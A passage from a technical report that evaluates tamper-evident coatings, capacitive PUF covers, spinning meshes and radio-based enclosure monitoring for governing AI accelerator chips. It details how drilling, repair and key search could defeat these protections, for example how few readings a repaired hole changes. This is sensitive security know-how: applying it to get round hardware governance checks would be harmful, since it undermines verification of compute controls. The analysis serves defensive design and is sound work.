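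If the particles are too fine, the differences between one sensor and the next average out, and measurement noise hides what remains. When noise is significant, the number of bits that a chip can extract therefore falls as the number of particles, n, grows. Skoric and colleagues derived a best value for n, which depends on the noise, the sensor's geometry and the electrical properties of the materials.

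By this theory, each sensor on the Philips chips contained 6.6 bits of entropy. Tuyls and colleagues extracted only 3 bits per sensor, because using more than eight bins would have made over a tenth of the symbols wrong.

### The Philips experiment

Tuyls and colleagues measured 36 chips, each with 31 sensors that were 120 micrometres on a side. One sensor on each chip served as the reference, and the other 30 gave a 90-bit fingerprint. The standard deviation was 18.8 units between readings from different sensors and 0.97 between repeated readings of the same sensor. Fingerprints from two different chips differed in about half their bits, as random bits would, while two fingerprints from the same chip differed in fewer than four.

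Allowing for four errors, an ideal code could extract about 66 bits of key from each chip, or 2.2 per sensor. One practical code would turn 63 of the 90 bits into a 45-bit key and leave the rest for a second code. A 128-bit key would need a 174-bit fingerprint from 58 sensors.

The researchers then used an ion beam to remove material from two patches of one chip's coating, each 100 micrometres square and about 1.5 micrometres deep. This changed 14 of the fingerprint's 90 bits, far more than the code could correct. In a comparison of individual sensors, the reading fell by 40 units under a patch of this size and by 34 under a patch only 15 micrometres square but 4 micrometres deep. Both changes are more than 30 times the usual noise. Sensors further away also registered the damage, because the beam left ions behind in the coating.

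These results show that shallow damage is easy to detect, but they are weaker evidence about the holes an expert would try to make. None of the patches went all the way through the coating, and an ion beam can make openings far narrower than 15 micrometres.

Scaling the design up to an AI accelerator could also make damage harder to detect. A chip with 300 sensors would have a 900-bit fingerprint, and a single error-correcting code with the same tolerance would repair 40 of those bits. The code would therefore treat damage that changed 14 bits as noise, and the chip would still recover the correct key. A designer can avoid this by dividing the sensors into small groups and making the key depend on every group. Sensor placement also matters, because the 58 sensors needed for a 128-bit key would occupy less than 1 square millimetre, while a large accelerator chip measures about 800. Covering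 the whole chip would take more than 55,000 sensors of the Philips size.

### Is the hardware read-proof?

Tuyls and colleagues call hardware read-proof if an enemy cannot read any information about the data stored in it. They call it tamper-proof if it contains data, such as the enroller's public key, that an enemy may be able to read but cannot change. Their rule for making a chip read-proof is "thou shalt not store secret keys in digital memory". An intruder who examines the memory of a switched-off chip will find helper data but no key.

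However, the damaged coating still contains most of the original fingerprint. In the experiment, 76 of the 90 bits survived. To find out how much this would help an intruder, the researchers considered the worst case, in which the intruder can see everything the chip measures after the damage. For a 128-bit key, they estimated that about 2^51 candidate keys would remain. (Putting their error rates into their formula gives a figure closer to 2^59.)

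The intrusion therefore reveals about 77 of the key's 128 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that it reveals "only a small amount of information". A computer testing a billion keys a second would search the remaining 2^51 candidates in 26 days. An owner with thousands of accelerators could do so much faster, and could also search 2^59. The experimental coating was therefore not read-proof by the strict definition, and with these parameters it would not stop the owner of a data centre in practice.

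A longer fingerprint can fix this, and Maringer and Hiller calculated how long it must be when an attacker destroys part of a PUF and reads the rest. They used wiretap coding, which encodes messages so that the intended receiver can decode them but an eavesdropper with a poorer signal cannot. Here the intact chip is the intended receiver, and the intruder, who has only the damaged fingerprint, is the eavesdropper.

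Maringer and Hiller found that, in one practical scenario, 128-bit security requires at least 459 measuring cells at 3 bits each, about eight times the 58 sensors in the Philips estimate. They also showed that 1,400 cells are enough even if the intruder loses only 18 or 36 percent of the readings, depending on the form in which the intruder obtains the rest. They calculated these figures for a foil around a circuit board, but their method also applies to chip coatings.

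The key must also survive normal use. Maringer and Hiller give the usual target as a failure probability between one in a million and one in a billion per key recovery. An owner who restarts 100,000 accelerator chips once a day would see about 36 failures a year at one in a million, or one about every 27 years at one in a billion. If every failure shut a chip down permanently, as in the Philips scheme, the owner would lose that many chips without any tampering.

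### Why an ordinary silicon PUF is not enough

A chip can also derive a key from its own circuits, without any coating. A static-RAM PUF uses the chip's memory cells, while a ring-oscillator PUF compares the speeds of identically designed loops of logic gates, which differ slightly because of manufacturing variations. Both are cheap because they need only standard circuitry, and both can identify a particular chip.

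But these PUFs measure only their own transistors. Someone can open the package and reach wiring elsewhere on the chip without disturbing them, and the chip will still recover the correct key at the next start-up. A verifier who receives a valid signature can tell that this is the right chip, but not whether someone has opened it. An inspector who reads "PUF-protected" on a data sheet would have to ask what the PUF measures. A PUF can reveal an intrusion only if its random material lies between the intruder and the circuits that need protection.

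### The uncoated side and the running chip

The coating protects only the face of the chip that has the sensors. Tuyls and colleagues left open whether the technique could also protect the back. This is a serious gap for AI accelerators, because manufacturers mount most large processors face down. The coating would be underneath, among the solder connections, and the unprotected back would face the heat sink. A coating on the back would also have to conduct the chip's heat. A coating on one chip also doesn't protect the memory chips beside it or the connections between them.

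The key is also exposed while the chip is running, because it sits in registers or working memory as ordinary digital data for as long as the chip needs it. If the chip measures the coating only at start-up, an intruder who breaks in afterwards won't be detected until the next restart, which could be weeks later on a busy training cluster. A battery-powered mesh, by contrast, responds immediately. A coated chip can reduce the risk by deleting the key after each use and measuring the coating again before the next, but it still has to hold the key while using it.

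An intruder may not need to damage the coating, because a chip's power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emissions can reveal information about the data it is processing. Established methods can protect the cryptographic circuits against this, but in 2006 the Philips researchers were still investigating whether their measurement circuit leaked information about the coating. They knew of no such leak at the time.

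### Better capacitors

Later researchers did more to improve the fingerprint than to test how it responds to tampering. *Comb Capacitor Structures for On-Chip Physical Uncloneable Function* (2009) describes how to make the comb sensors in a single step, in the last metal layer of a standard chip process, and how to adjust the coating's composition to make the capacitances vary as much as possible.

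Biba, Boche and colleagues (2022), in *Fabrication and Characterization of 2-Bit per Capacitor as Functional Structures*, considered the variation in earlier coatings still too small. Even a measuring instrument warming up could change some of the bits. Their capacitors have a glass layer with random holes, which they made by mixing in aluminium particles and then dissolving them. A metal electrode covers the glass and extends into the holes, where only about 5 nanometres of insulator separate it from the silicon, compared with 200 nanometres elsewhere. The capacitance therefore depends strongly on how much of the area the holes occupy.

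Biba and colleagues made 49 chips on each of three wafers, with 195 capacitors per chip. With silicon dioxide as the insulator, capacitances ranged from 3 to 36 picofarads, compared with an average of about 0.18 picofarads on the Philips chips. At 2 bits per capacitor, each chip had a 390-bit fingerprint, and the error rate was as low as 0.21 percent at room temperature.

This is a much more stable fingerprint, but nobody knows yet whether it is also tamper-evident. Biba and colleagues didn't test how damage to the capacitors would change the readings. The chips had no readout circuit, so the team took the measurements with laboratory equipment. They left the effects of temperature and ageing for later work.

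### Optical coatings

A random material can also be read with light. According to *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018), optical PUFs began as tags of reflective particles meant to identify individual strategic weapons. That use closely resembles inspecting governed chips. An inspector photographs the tag and compares the picture with an earlier one, so the chip needs neither power nor a key.

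A recent design of this kind, from Purdue University, labels chip packages with random patterns of gold nanoparticles (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*). A microscope records the particles' positions and sizes, and a neural network later classifies any changes as ordinary wear or tampering. The network was 97.6 percent accurate, even when the tampering included tears that a forger had filled with new particles, but most of this tampering was simulated on a computer. If the network misclassified 2.4 percent of intact chips, an inspector who checked 300 of them would get about seven false alarms.

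Hasan and ElKabbash (2026), in *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor*, propose a live alarm instead. A small laser inside the package sends a beam into a thin transparent layer, and the reflected beam is shifted slightly sideways by an amount that depends on the layer's thickness. In their simulations, removing 1 nanometre of material moved the beam by 5.3 nanometres, and they estimate from this that a sensor could detect the loss of about 28 nanometres. A narrow hole must be deeper than a wide one for the sensor to detect it.

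Hasan and ElKabbash have not built the sensor. It would measure a thickness, which can be the same on every chip, so it would not provide an unclonable fingerprint. The laser and detector also need power, so an unplugged chip would again need a battery. The University of Arizona's *BEOL-Optical Tamper Detection in CMOS Packaging and BEOL Structures* describes a related invention, with optical features inside the chip's wiring layers, but gives no test results.

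Other optical designs cover more than one chip. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a transparent polymer layer that carries light from LEDs across a circuit board and turns it into a pattern that changes after tampering. This layer protects only the top of the board.

*Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2025) describes a device with a camera and five LEDs embedded in clear resin full of glitter, inside a light-tight box. The camera photographs the reflections, and the device turns the picture into a key. It uses bins and stored offsets much like those in the example above, with pixel brightness in place of capacitance. The key depends on all parts of the picture, so averaging cannot hide local damage. To reduce noise, the device combines 20 pictures into an average. Most of the best results came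 from exposures of 40 to 55 seconds, so one reading takes about a quarter of an hour, although brighter LEDs might shorten this.

Moeskops and colleagues put the prototype through 23 temperature cycles between −10 and 60 °C. The picture changed at first and then settled, so they recommend completing the cycles before enrolment. They then drilled holes of increasing size and concluded that the device could detect a hole only 0.1 millimetres wide. The evidence for this is doubtful because, as they mention, a picture from before the drilling already matched the reference about as poorly as the one taken after the 0.1-millimetre hole. Something other than the hole probably caused much of the mismatch. With the narrowest bins they tried, matches began to drop sharply when the hole was about 1 millimetre wide.

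## Covers and envelopes that protect a circuit board without a battery

In 2018 Vincent Immler, Johannes Obermaier and others at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, extended the principle of the chip coating to a whole circuit board. Their envelope, B-TREPID, contains a mesh of copper tracks that works as a PUF. The envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres, is about 0.3 millimetres thick and wraps around a casing that holds the board, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* by Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues.

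The B-TREPID envelope needed a customised manufacturing process. In 2019 Immler and colleagues presented a cover that any maker of flexible printed circuits (plastic films with copper tracks) could produce, so it does not depend on a single supplier. Each board needs one cover above and one below. The envelope and the cover respond to temperature changes and drilling in the same way, but published tests of the cover are more extensive, with 115 samples compared with 50 for the envelope.

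Neither design has a battery, so nothing monitors the mesh while the device is unplugged. An intruder can work undisturbed, but the device will start again only if the mesh still has the electrical properties it had at enrolment.

### Two layers of electrodes between two shields

The cover is a film 0.24 millimetres thick, and the tested version is 14 centimetres square. Two layers of copper tracks run through its middle, with 12 micrometres of plastic between them. Each layer contains 16 electrodes, which are long tracks that together fill the area. The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide. Electrodes in one layer transmit an electrical signal and those in the other receive it.

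Every transmitting electrode crosses every receiving electrode, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, or nodes. In each node, the two tracks overlap at about 1,800 points. Each overlap acts as a capacitor of about 27 femtofarads (1 fF = 10⁻¹⁵ farads), so the node has a total capacitance of about 50,000 fF.

Etching never produces perfectly smooth or uniform tracks, so this value varies a little from node to node and from cover to cover. The Philips researchers had to mix random particles into their coating, but these covers rely only on ordinary manufacturing variation.

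A grounded copper shield lies on each side of the two electrode layers. The shields keep out electrical interference and make the cover harder to tamper with. If someone removes part of a shield or disconnects it from ground, the measurement gets worse and eventually fails.

### From power-on to a running device

When the power comes on, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) under the cover checks the mesh for damage. It sends a signal into each electrode and looks for it at the other end. If the signal doesn't arrive, the track is broken, and if it appears on another electrode, two tracks are touching.

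The microcontroller then measures the capacitances. One pass over the cover takes about 38 milliseconds, and the microcontroller averages ten passes to reduce noise, which takes 0.38 seconds. It sorts the results into bins and uses helper data to recover the key, much as the coated chip does. The key decrypts the firmware and other secrets, which the device keeps in permanent memory only in encrypted form. If damage to the cover has changed the key, the firmware stays unreadable.

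The Philips coating was measured only at start-up, which left a running chip exposed. The cover's microcontroller continues to measure the mesh while the device is running, and any of four findings makes it erase the secrets in working memory:

- a track is broken or touches another track;
- a node has moved too far from its value at start-up;
- a node has changed too much since the previous measurement;
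- a node's total capacitance differs from the average of all nodes by more than about 15 percent.

The microcontroller continuously sends the main processor a signal whose frequency changes at random, and the processor erases its secrets if the signal stops. This is meant to keep an intruder from disabling the microcontroller before it can send an alarm.

The measuring system draws about 0.6 watts, more than 8,000 times the average power available from the five-year battery in the earlier example. This illustrates the argument in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that batteries supply too little power for sensitive measurement.

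### Why a femtofarad is hard to imitate

An intruder who cuts a track in a resistive mesh can try to replace it with a resistor of the same value. The connecting wires add very little resistance, so the monitoring circuit may not detect the replacement.

A capacitive mesh makes such a substitution much harder because the fingerprint depends on differences of at most about 132 fF between nodes of 50,000 fF each, or roughly a quarter of one percent. Any wire, tool or piece of metal near the tracks also changes the capacitance. Immler and colleagues report that even a state-of-the-art microprobe adds more than 20 fF, while the typical variation they measured was about 30 fF. To go unnoticed, a bypass would have to match the original capacitance of every affected node to within a few femtofarads.

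The device faces the same difficulty when it tries to measure such small differences. It solves the problem by driving two neighbouring transmitting electrodes with equal and opposite alternating voltages. At a receiving electrode that crosses both, the two currents largely cancel. What remains has the size

I = ωV · |C₁ − C₂|

where V is the voltage, ω is its angular frequency, and C₁ and C₂ are the capacitances of the two nodes. The 50,000 fF that the nodes have in common drops out, and so do variations in thickness that affect a whole region of the cover. The 16 transmitting electrodes form 8 pairs, so the 256 nodes yield 8 × 16 = 128 differential readings.

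Damage that affects both members of a pair equally also partly cancels out, so the device measures each node's total capacitance separately. The totals contribute nothing to the key because they depend mainly on the mesh's design and on manufacturing variations that affect a whole cover at once. An intruder would still have to restore both the totals and the differences within pairs.

### How much entropy a cover holds

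Each node adds up 1,800 small random variations, so its capacitance follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve and Δ is the smallest step the device can distinguish, the entropy of one reading in bits is

H = log₂((σ/Δ) · √(2πe))

The factor √(2πe) is about 4.13. Immler and colleagues took σ = 7.7 fF and Δ = 1 fF for their design calculation. The expression in brackets is then 31.8, and H is very nearly 5 bits, the entropy of a choice among 32 equally likely values.

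The difference between two independent nodes varies √2 times as much as either node does. This adds log₂√2, or half a bit, and brings each reading to 5.5 bits. The total is 704 bits for 128 readings.

This figure is only theoretical, partly because a step of 1 fF is smaller than the noise in a single reading, which has a standard deviation of 1.7 fF. On the other hand, the 115 covers varied more than the calculation assumed, with a standard deviation of 29.6 fF between differential readings. In practice, the bins must be wide enough that noise rarely moves a reading into the next bin, and wider still if the device must work in both heat and cold.

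| Conditions | σ | Bin width | Bits per reading | Bits for 128 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design calculation | 10.9 fF | 1 fF | 5.5 | 704 |
| Single readings at room temperature | 29.6 fF | 11.3 fF | 3.45 | 442 |
| Average of ten readings at room temperature | 29.6 fF | 3.4 fF | 5.2 | 665 |
| Average of ten readings, −20 to +60 °C | 29.6 fF | 6.6 fF | 4.18 | 535 |
| The same, as min-entropy | 29.6 fF | 6.6 fF | 3.46 | 443 |

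The last row matters most for security because an attacker would guess the most likely value first. With bins of 6.6 fF, the most likely bin contains about 9 percent of all readings, which corresponds to 3.46 bits of min-entropy.

Even 443 bits would be more than enough for a 128-bit key if an intruder had to guess them all, but a drilled cover keeps most of its fingerprint. Its security therefore depends on how many readings the hole destroys.

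### What drilling did to the covers

Immler and colleagues drilled holes into several covers. They knew the design thoroughly and could switch off its defences. When a hole severed a track, they had to disable the check for broken tracks, because the device would otherwise have detected the damage at once. They compared the readings from before and after each attack.

| Damage to the cover | Readings changed, out of 128 | Min-entropy destroyed |
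|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, first cover | 127 | Nearly all |
| 0.3 mm hole, second cover | 47 | At least 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | About 28 bits |

The 80 bits are a minimum that follows from the layout. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one electrode in each layer. Losing a transmitting electrode spoils the 16 readings of its pair, and losing a receiving electrode spoils 8 readings, one for each transmitting pair. One reading belongs to both groups, so the hole destroys at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 readings of 3.46 bits each.

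The 5-millimetre hole was large enough for a probe that picks up a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The researchers made this attack easier than it would be in reality by exposing the chip in advance, leaving out the heat sink that would have been in the way, and making part of the repair before they mounted the cover. Even so, 18 readings changed. The smaller repaired hole changed only 8, but the researchers knew of no way to compromise the device through a hole that small. In all four cases, the total capacitances also changed enough to reveal the attack.

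Whether the lost entropy protects the key depends on the attacker's computing power. Suppose an owner has extracted the remaining readings and the helper data, and controls 100,000 computers that each test a billion keys a second. Searching 2^80 possibilities would take these computers almost 400 years, but searching 2^62 would take about 13 hours. One computer could search 2^28 in less than a second.

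The error-correcting code makes the search easier still, because an attacker can leave some wrong readings for it to repair. Immler and colleagues left the choice of code to later work, but they expected temperature changes to produce as many as three to five wrong readings, so the code must correct about that many. If it corrects any five errors, an attacker who has lost 18 readings has to guess only 13 of them, or about 45 bits. A single computer could do this in ten hours. After the small repaired hole, three correct guesses would be enough.

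An attacker may also face less than 3.46 bits of uncertainty about each damaged reading, because nearby nodes resemble each other slightly. In a talk on the same work, Immler and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knows the surrounding readings faces an average of 3.1 to 3.7 bits of uncertainty about a missing one. At 3.1 bits, an unrepaired 0.3-millimetre hole would destroy about 71 bits instead of 80.

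After a good repair, then, the cover relies heavily on its alarms. These can work only if the intruder has not disabled the chip that checks them, whereas losing the key gives protection even without a working alarm. The researchers conceded in their talk that a cover made from standard components has its limits, "especially regarding repairs". They suggested embedding random particles in the film or using special materials for the tracks to make repairs harder. They had also planned, but not built, a mesh that combines different pieces of the cover for each measurement.

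### Heat, cold and ageing

Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C. Most of the temperature drift affects all the readings of an electrode pair alike, so the device removes it by subtracting the pair's average. In the readings they examined in detail, all from one pair, less than 1.7 fF of drift remained. They widened the bins to allow for it and concluded that the code would not have to correct more errors than before.

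This conclusion seems too optimistic for the cover as a whole. Garb and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 temperature data and found much larger changes after the same correction. Between 20 and 60 °C, most readings moved by up to about 9 fF, and the largest change was about 20 fF. A reading in the centre of a 6.6 fF bin leaves that bin after moving 3.3 fF. Many readings in a hot device could therefore end up in the wrong bin without anyone touching the cover.

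The covers withstood ageing well. Immler and colleagues repeatedly dried them at 110 °C and then kept them at 90 °C and 85 percent humidity. Afterwards, most capacitance readings returned to within 0.4 fF of their original values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps at the edges, which had moved because the researchers had not yet fixed them in place with resin.

### What the tests left out

The test results apply to an intruder who makes a hole at least 0.3 millimetres wide through the mesh. A 0.1-millimetre hole can miss the tracks. Immler and colleagues argued that a hole narrower than 0.3 millimetres would be of little use, because the board lies 7.4 millimetres below the surface and thin drills are too short to reach it. They also considered lasers impractical. Three years later, however, Garb and colleagues accepted that lasers can generally make holes tens of micrometres wide,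 and that error correction cannot deal with holes that small. A thicker casing helps because a deeper hole has to be wider.

A secure seam is supposed to join the edges of the cover to the board, but Immler and colleagues left it out of their study, which is a larger omission. They expected anyone who pried the cover off to crack its tracks, because the film is meant to be bent only once, but they did not test this on a finished product with its resin and seam. An owner with thousands of devices could practise on the seam many times.

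The researchers also had no suitable equipment for replacing a damaged piece of one cover with a piece of another. They expected differences between production batches to make such a patch detectable. They offered no opinion on chemical solvents, which were outside their expertise. The cover cannot, by itself, ensure that the device has enough stored energy to erase its working memory if someone cuts the power during an attack.

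X-ray scans of the covers penetrated the copper shields, but even the three-dimensional images showed only a regular mesh, from which the capacitances could not be worked out. A small error in estimating each overlap would add up over the 1,800 overlaps in a node.

Immler and colleagues aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, and in their talk they called the result "only a tiny step" towards replacing batteries.

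### A sensor chip and a second enrolment

The first measuring circuit took up a large part of the board. Its successor is a chip about 5 millimetres square that sits inside the B-TREPID envelope and takes 16 readings at once. *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures* describes a chip of this kind that measures more than 128 nodes in 19.7 milliseconds. A shorter measurement gives an intruder less time between checks. But the smaller chip is less accurate, and Garb and colleagues used data from the original circuit for their analysis.

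*FORTRESS* (2021) combines the envelope and its sensor chip into a complete security module and describes how to protect the module throughout its life, including during shipping. Unlike a battery-powered card, the module can be shipped switched off. If shipping alters the mesh, the module can be enrolled again on arrival.

The device can enrol a second time because, in the scheme Garb and colleagues recommend, the key is a random number that the helper data links to the fingerprint. To do so, it measures the mesh again, chooses a new key and stores new helper data.

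This is convenient for a company that wants to keep ageing modules in service, and Immler and colleagues also suggested re-enrolling old covers in the field. On a governed chip, letting the owner re-enrol a cover would be dangerous, because a device that has enrolled a drilled and repaired cover accepts the damaged fingerprint as normal.

### How much of the key survives a partial break

Ordinary error correction cannot distinguish a change in a reading caused by heat from one caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues therefore looked for a code that would recover the key from a warm but intact cover but not from one that had been drilled.

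They first ruled out some common methods. Building the key only from the most reliable readings reduces errors, but damage to an unused part of the cover then no longer affects the key. If a Gray code is used to convert each reading into binary digits, bins far apart can differ by only a few digits, so a violent change can look like a minor error. An earlier proposal corrected only small movements into a neighbouring bin. This preserves the large changes caused by an attack, but it doesn't account for the patterns of damage that a drill produces across groups of readings.

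Their own solution is a wiretap code of the kind described earlier, built from polar codes. A polar code mixes 128 input symbols so that, after decoding, some positions are much more reliable than others. Garb and colleagues simulated how well an intact device and an intruder with a drilled cover could read each position, and then divided the positions into three groups:

- Positions that even the intact device reads poorly carry a fixed value that everyone knows.
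- Positions that both can read carry random filler.
- Positions that the intact device reads well and the intruder reads poorly carry the secret.

With eight bins per reading, the intact device could reliably read 102 of the 128 positions. An intruder could also read 22 of these, which left 80 for the secret. The 102 symbols contain 306 bits, including the filler. The intruder would still be uncertain about 100 bits, and no data centre could search 2^100 possibilities.

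Greater reliability reduces this protection. The intruder's uncertainty rises to 131 bits if the designers accept one error in 10,000 for each position, and falls to 100 bits if they demand one in a million. At the stricter setting and 20 °C, the intact device failed to recover its key in one to four of every million attempts, depending on the decoding method.

Garb and colleagues obtained these results from 100,000 fingerprints simulated from the statistics of real covers. The code is designed for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, a much narrower range than in the 2019 tests. The model also assumes that the hole destroys at least one electrode in each layer. An intruder who repaired the tracks would get better readings, so the 100-bit figure probably would not apply.

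The stored offsets, which move each reading to the centre of its bin, raise a further doubt about the 100-bit result, which depends on them. Without offsets, the same eight-bin design leaves the intruder only 22 bits of uncertainty at the same reliability, and the best design with 32 bins leaves 57. But Garb and colleagues used bins that are all equally likely, and they acknowledged that the offsets then reveal something about the readings. They considered this acceptable because the offsets are stored inside the enclosure and are difficult to access, but the code is meant to protect the key from someone who has already broken in.

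### More nodes than the cover has

Maringer and Hiller removed this leak in their 2025 analysis. Their method stores where the reading falls within its bin as a proportion of that bin's probability, rather than its distance from the bin's centre. A value of 0.3, for example, means that 30 percent of the readings in the bin are lower. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely in every bin, so the stored number does not reveal which bin is correct.

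With the leak removed, they could calculate how large a mesh must be. They showed that earlier helper-data schemes cannot reach the required security without revealing something about the secret. They also found that 128-bit security needs at least 459 readings, more than three and a half times the 128 that the cover provides. A code for only 100 bits would need fewer, but probably still many more than 128.

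The other figure, 1,400 readings, is for an attacker who loses 18 percent of the digital values. One unrepaired hole in the 2019 cover does that much damage, destroying at least 23 of the 128 readings.

Dividing the same cover into more nodes would only partly solve the problem, because each reading would contain less information. Increasing the number of readings from 128 to 1,400 would leave each node with about an eleventh of its 1,800 overlaps. Under the statistical model that Immler and colleagues used, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of about √11, from 29.6 to 8.9 fF. With 6.6 fF bins, each reading would then contain about 2.5 bits instead of 4.2, less than the 3 bits that Maringer and Hiller assumed. The designers could reduce the noise and use narrower bins, or keep the nodes at their present size and enlarge the mesh to about 0.2 square metres.

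The repaired 0.3-millimetre hole would remain a problem because it changed only 8 of the 128 readings, or about 6 percent. Maringer and Hiller showed that 1,400 readings are enough for a loss three times as large. A design meant to withstand expert repair would need either an even larger mesh or tracks that are much harder to mend. Maringer and Hiller also left it to others to construct a practical code for their scheme.

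## Radio and moving-mesh methods for larger enclosures

A capacitive cover 14 centimetres square can protect one circuit board, but a server has a much larger surface. The Dell PowerEdge 2850, an older rack server, measures 45 by 76 by 9 centimetres and would need about 46 times as much mesh. If the tracks and gaps were each 100 micrometres wide, as on the cover, a single layer would contain about 4.5 kilometres of track. A single break looks like an intrusion, so the whole track has to leave the factory intact and survive years of heating, cooling and vibration. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) name ageing and environmental changes among the reasons why meshes are hard to extend to a whole server case. They add that servers need repairs, but a mesh cannot be resealed once opened.

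A short circuit is harder to detect in a larger mesh because it changes the resistance by a smaller percentage. Götte and Scheuermann (2022) calculate in *Can't Touch This* that short-circuiting a patch 5 millimetres square changes the resistance of a 10-centimetre-square mesh by about 0.25 percent. In one continuous mesh around a whole server, the same patch would change the resistance by less than 0.003 percent, which is less than the effect of warming a copper mesh by a hundredth of a degree. A designer can divide the mesh into many sections and measure each separately, but this takes more circuits and connections.

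Better measurement helps too. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a circuit that sends short electrical pulses along the tracks and uses the echoes as a fingerprint. The parts cost less than 10 euros. However, somebody still has to make the mesh and keep it intact over the whole surface.

Two other methods avoid the fine mesh. One spins a coarse mesh so fast that an intruder cannot work on it. The other fills the enclosure with radio waves and checks for changes in how they travel.

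Radio and moving-mesh methods leave less lasting evidence than a drilled coating or cover, which stays damaged after the intruder has gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on such lasting damage when it seals nuclear material. As Götte and Scheuermann describe, its metal seals contain random scratches and blobs of solder, which inspectors record at the start and a laboratory compares at the end. Nothing has to be switched on in between. A live alarm, by contrast, exists only while a sensor is measuring. For the alarm to serve as evidence at the next inspection, the device must store it immediately in a form the owner cannot undo, for example by erasing a key, or send it to someone the owner does not control.

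### A coarse mesh in motion

To bypass a stationary mesh, an intruder needs steady contact with its tracks. Manufacturers make this difficult by using very fine tracks, whereas Götte and Scheuermann do so by moving the mesh quickly.

In their inertial hardware security module, a cage of ordinary printed circuit boards spins around the protected computer. The boards contain the mesh. The computer stands still, so its power and network cables can enter through a hollow shaft. An accelerometer on the cage measures the centrifugal acceleration

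a = ω²r

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and r is the accelerometer's distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, ω is about 105. Ten centimetres from the axis, the acceleration is then about 1,100 metres per second squared, or more than 100 g (100 times normal gravity). If an intruder slows the cage to half speed, the acceleration falls to a quarter, which any commercial accelerometer can detect. The circuit on the cage reports this to the computer, and the computer destroys its secrets.

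An intruder who leaves the cage spinning has to work on tracks that pass at more than 10 metres per second. A person could not rotate with the cage, because people can tolerate only about 20 g for more than a moment. A machine could, but to stay within the same 5-millimetre window for ten seconds it would have to match the cage's speed to within 0.05 revolutions per minute, while doing work as delicate as soldering at over 100 g. Götte and Scheuermann consider such a machine infeasible, but they did not test this. Their view seems reasonable for a small workshop, though a state with several years to work on the problem might be able to build one.

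Because the mesh moves, it also doesn't need to cover everything at once. It can consist of strips with gaps between them, as long as the strips sweep past every part of the computer. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a full turn takes 60 milliseconds, so a strip would soon hit a probe pushed through a gap.

Air can flow through the same gaps. Götte and Scheuermann compare this air cooling with a conventional module, where heat has to pass through resin. A 5-millimetre layer of thermally conductive epoxy, 5 centimetres square, warms by 2 °C per watt, so a chip allowed to run 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air can give off at most 30 watts. An ordinary processor cooler with a fan warms by about 0.1 °C per watt, which raises the limit to 600 watts.

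### What the spinning prototype showed

Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype with room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers. A hobby drone motor turned the cage. The prototype vibrated but ran at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench.

The circuit on the cage needs power and a data connection, but wires would twist. The researchers pointed a lamp at six solar cells on the cage and sent data in both directions by infrared light. Both links worked at full speed. A few small lithium cells could run the cage's electronics for several years.

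After calibration, the automotive accelerometer's readings were within 0.5 percent of the calculated acceleration at speeds above 300 revolutions per minute. Because acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, this error corresponds to a speed change of only about 0.25 percent. Shaking seems unlikely to cause false alarms, since the 2011 Tohoku earthquake reached about 0.3 g, compared with 100 g in normal operation.

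These tests show that the moving parts and the sensor can work, but the researchers did not attack the module, so the tests don't show how well it would withstand an intruder. Its known weak spot is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and must have an opening. Götte and Scheuermann suggest protecting this area with a second, independently rotating disc or mesh, but the prototype has neither.

Power consumption is the main practical drawback. They estimate that the motor would use at most about 10 watts, which is little for a server but more than 100,000 times what the five-year battery in the earlier example can supply. A laptop battery would keep the cage turning for about ten hours, so a two-day delivery would need five to ten such batteries. Spare modules in storage would also need power to keep spinning.

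Bearings also wear out, and a cage that stops has to be treated as an intrusion. *Can't touch this*, Götte and Scheuermann's conference slides on the design, calls longevity "unproblematic" and points to PC fans and hard disks, but when a fan fails, a technician just replaces it. The paper offers a partial solution in which the accelerometer detects the vibrations of a worn bearing early, so the module can copy its secrets to a spare module and delete its own. A technician with a cryptographic token can also stop a module for repair without triggering the alarm. For governed chips, the verifier would have to issue these tokens and probably watch the repair.

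The shape is awkward for anything as large as a server. A cage rotating around the long axis of the PowerEdge would need a diameter of about 46 centimetres, so a server 9 centimetres high would take up the height of five. A cage rotating around a vertical axis would be about 88 centimetres across and would not fit in a standard rack. The method therefore suits a compact module better than existing servers.

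The spinning mesh provides only a live alarm. An intruder may damage the boards, but Götte and Scheuermann chose boards that are cheap and easy to replace, and the module can be taken apart without special equipment. An owner could fit new boards and restart the cage. The only lasting sign of the intrusion is that the module has lost its secrets, including the cryptographic identity it uses to prove its status.

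### Radio waves inside a server case

Anti-Tamper Radio monitors the space inside an enclosure instead of its surface. One antenna in a metal case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off walls, circuit boards and cables, so the receiver picks up many delayed copies of the signal. These copies strengthen one another at some frequencies and cancel out at others. The pattern of signal strength across frequencies is a fingerprint of the case and its contents, and it changes when anything alters the paths of the waves.

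The device takes a reference measurement while the case is known to be intact and then keeps comparing new measurements with it. For each frequency, Staat and colleagues calculate

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

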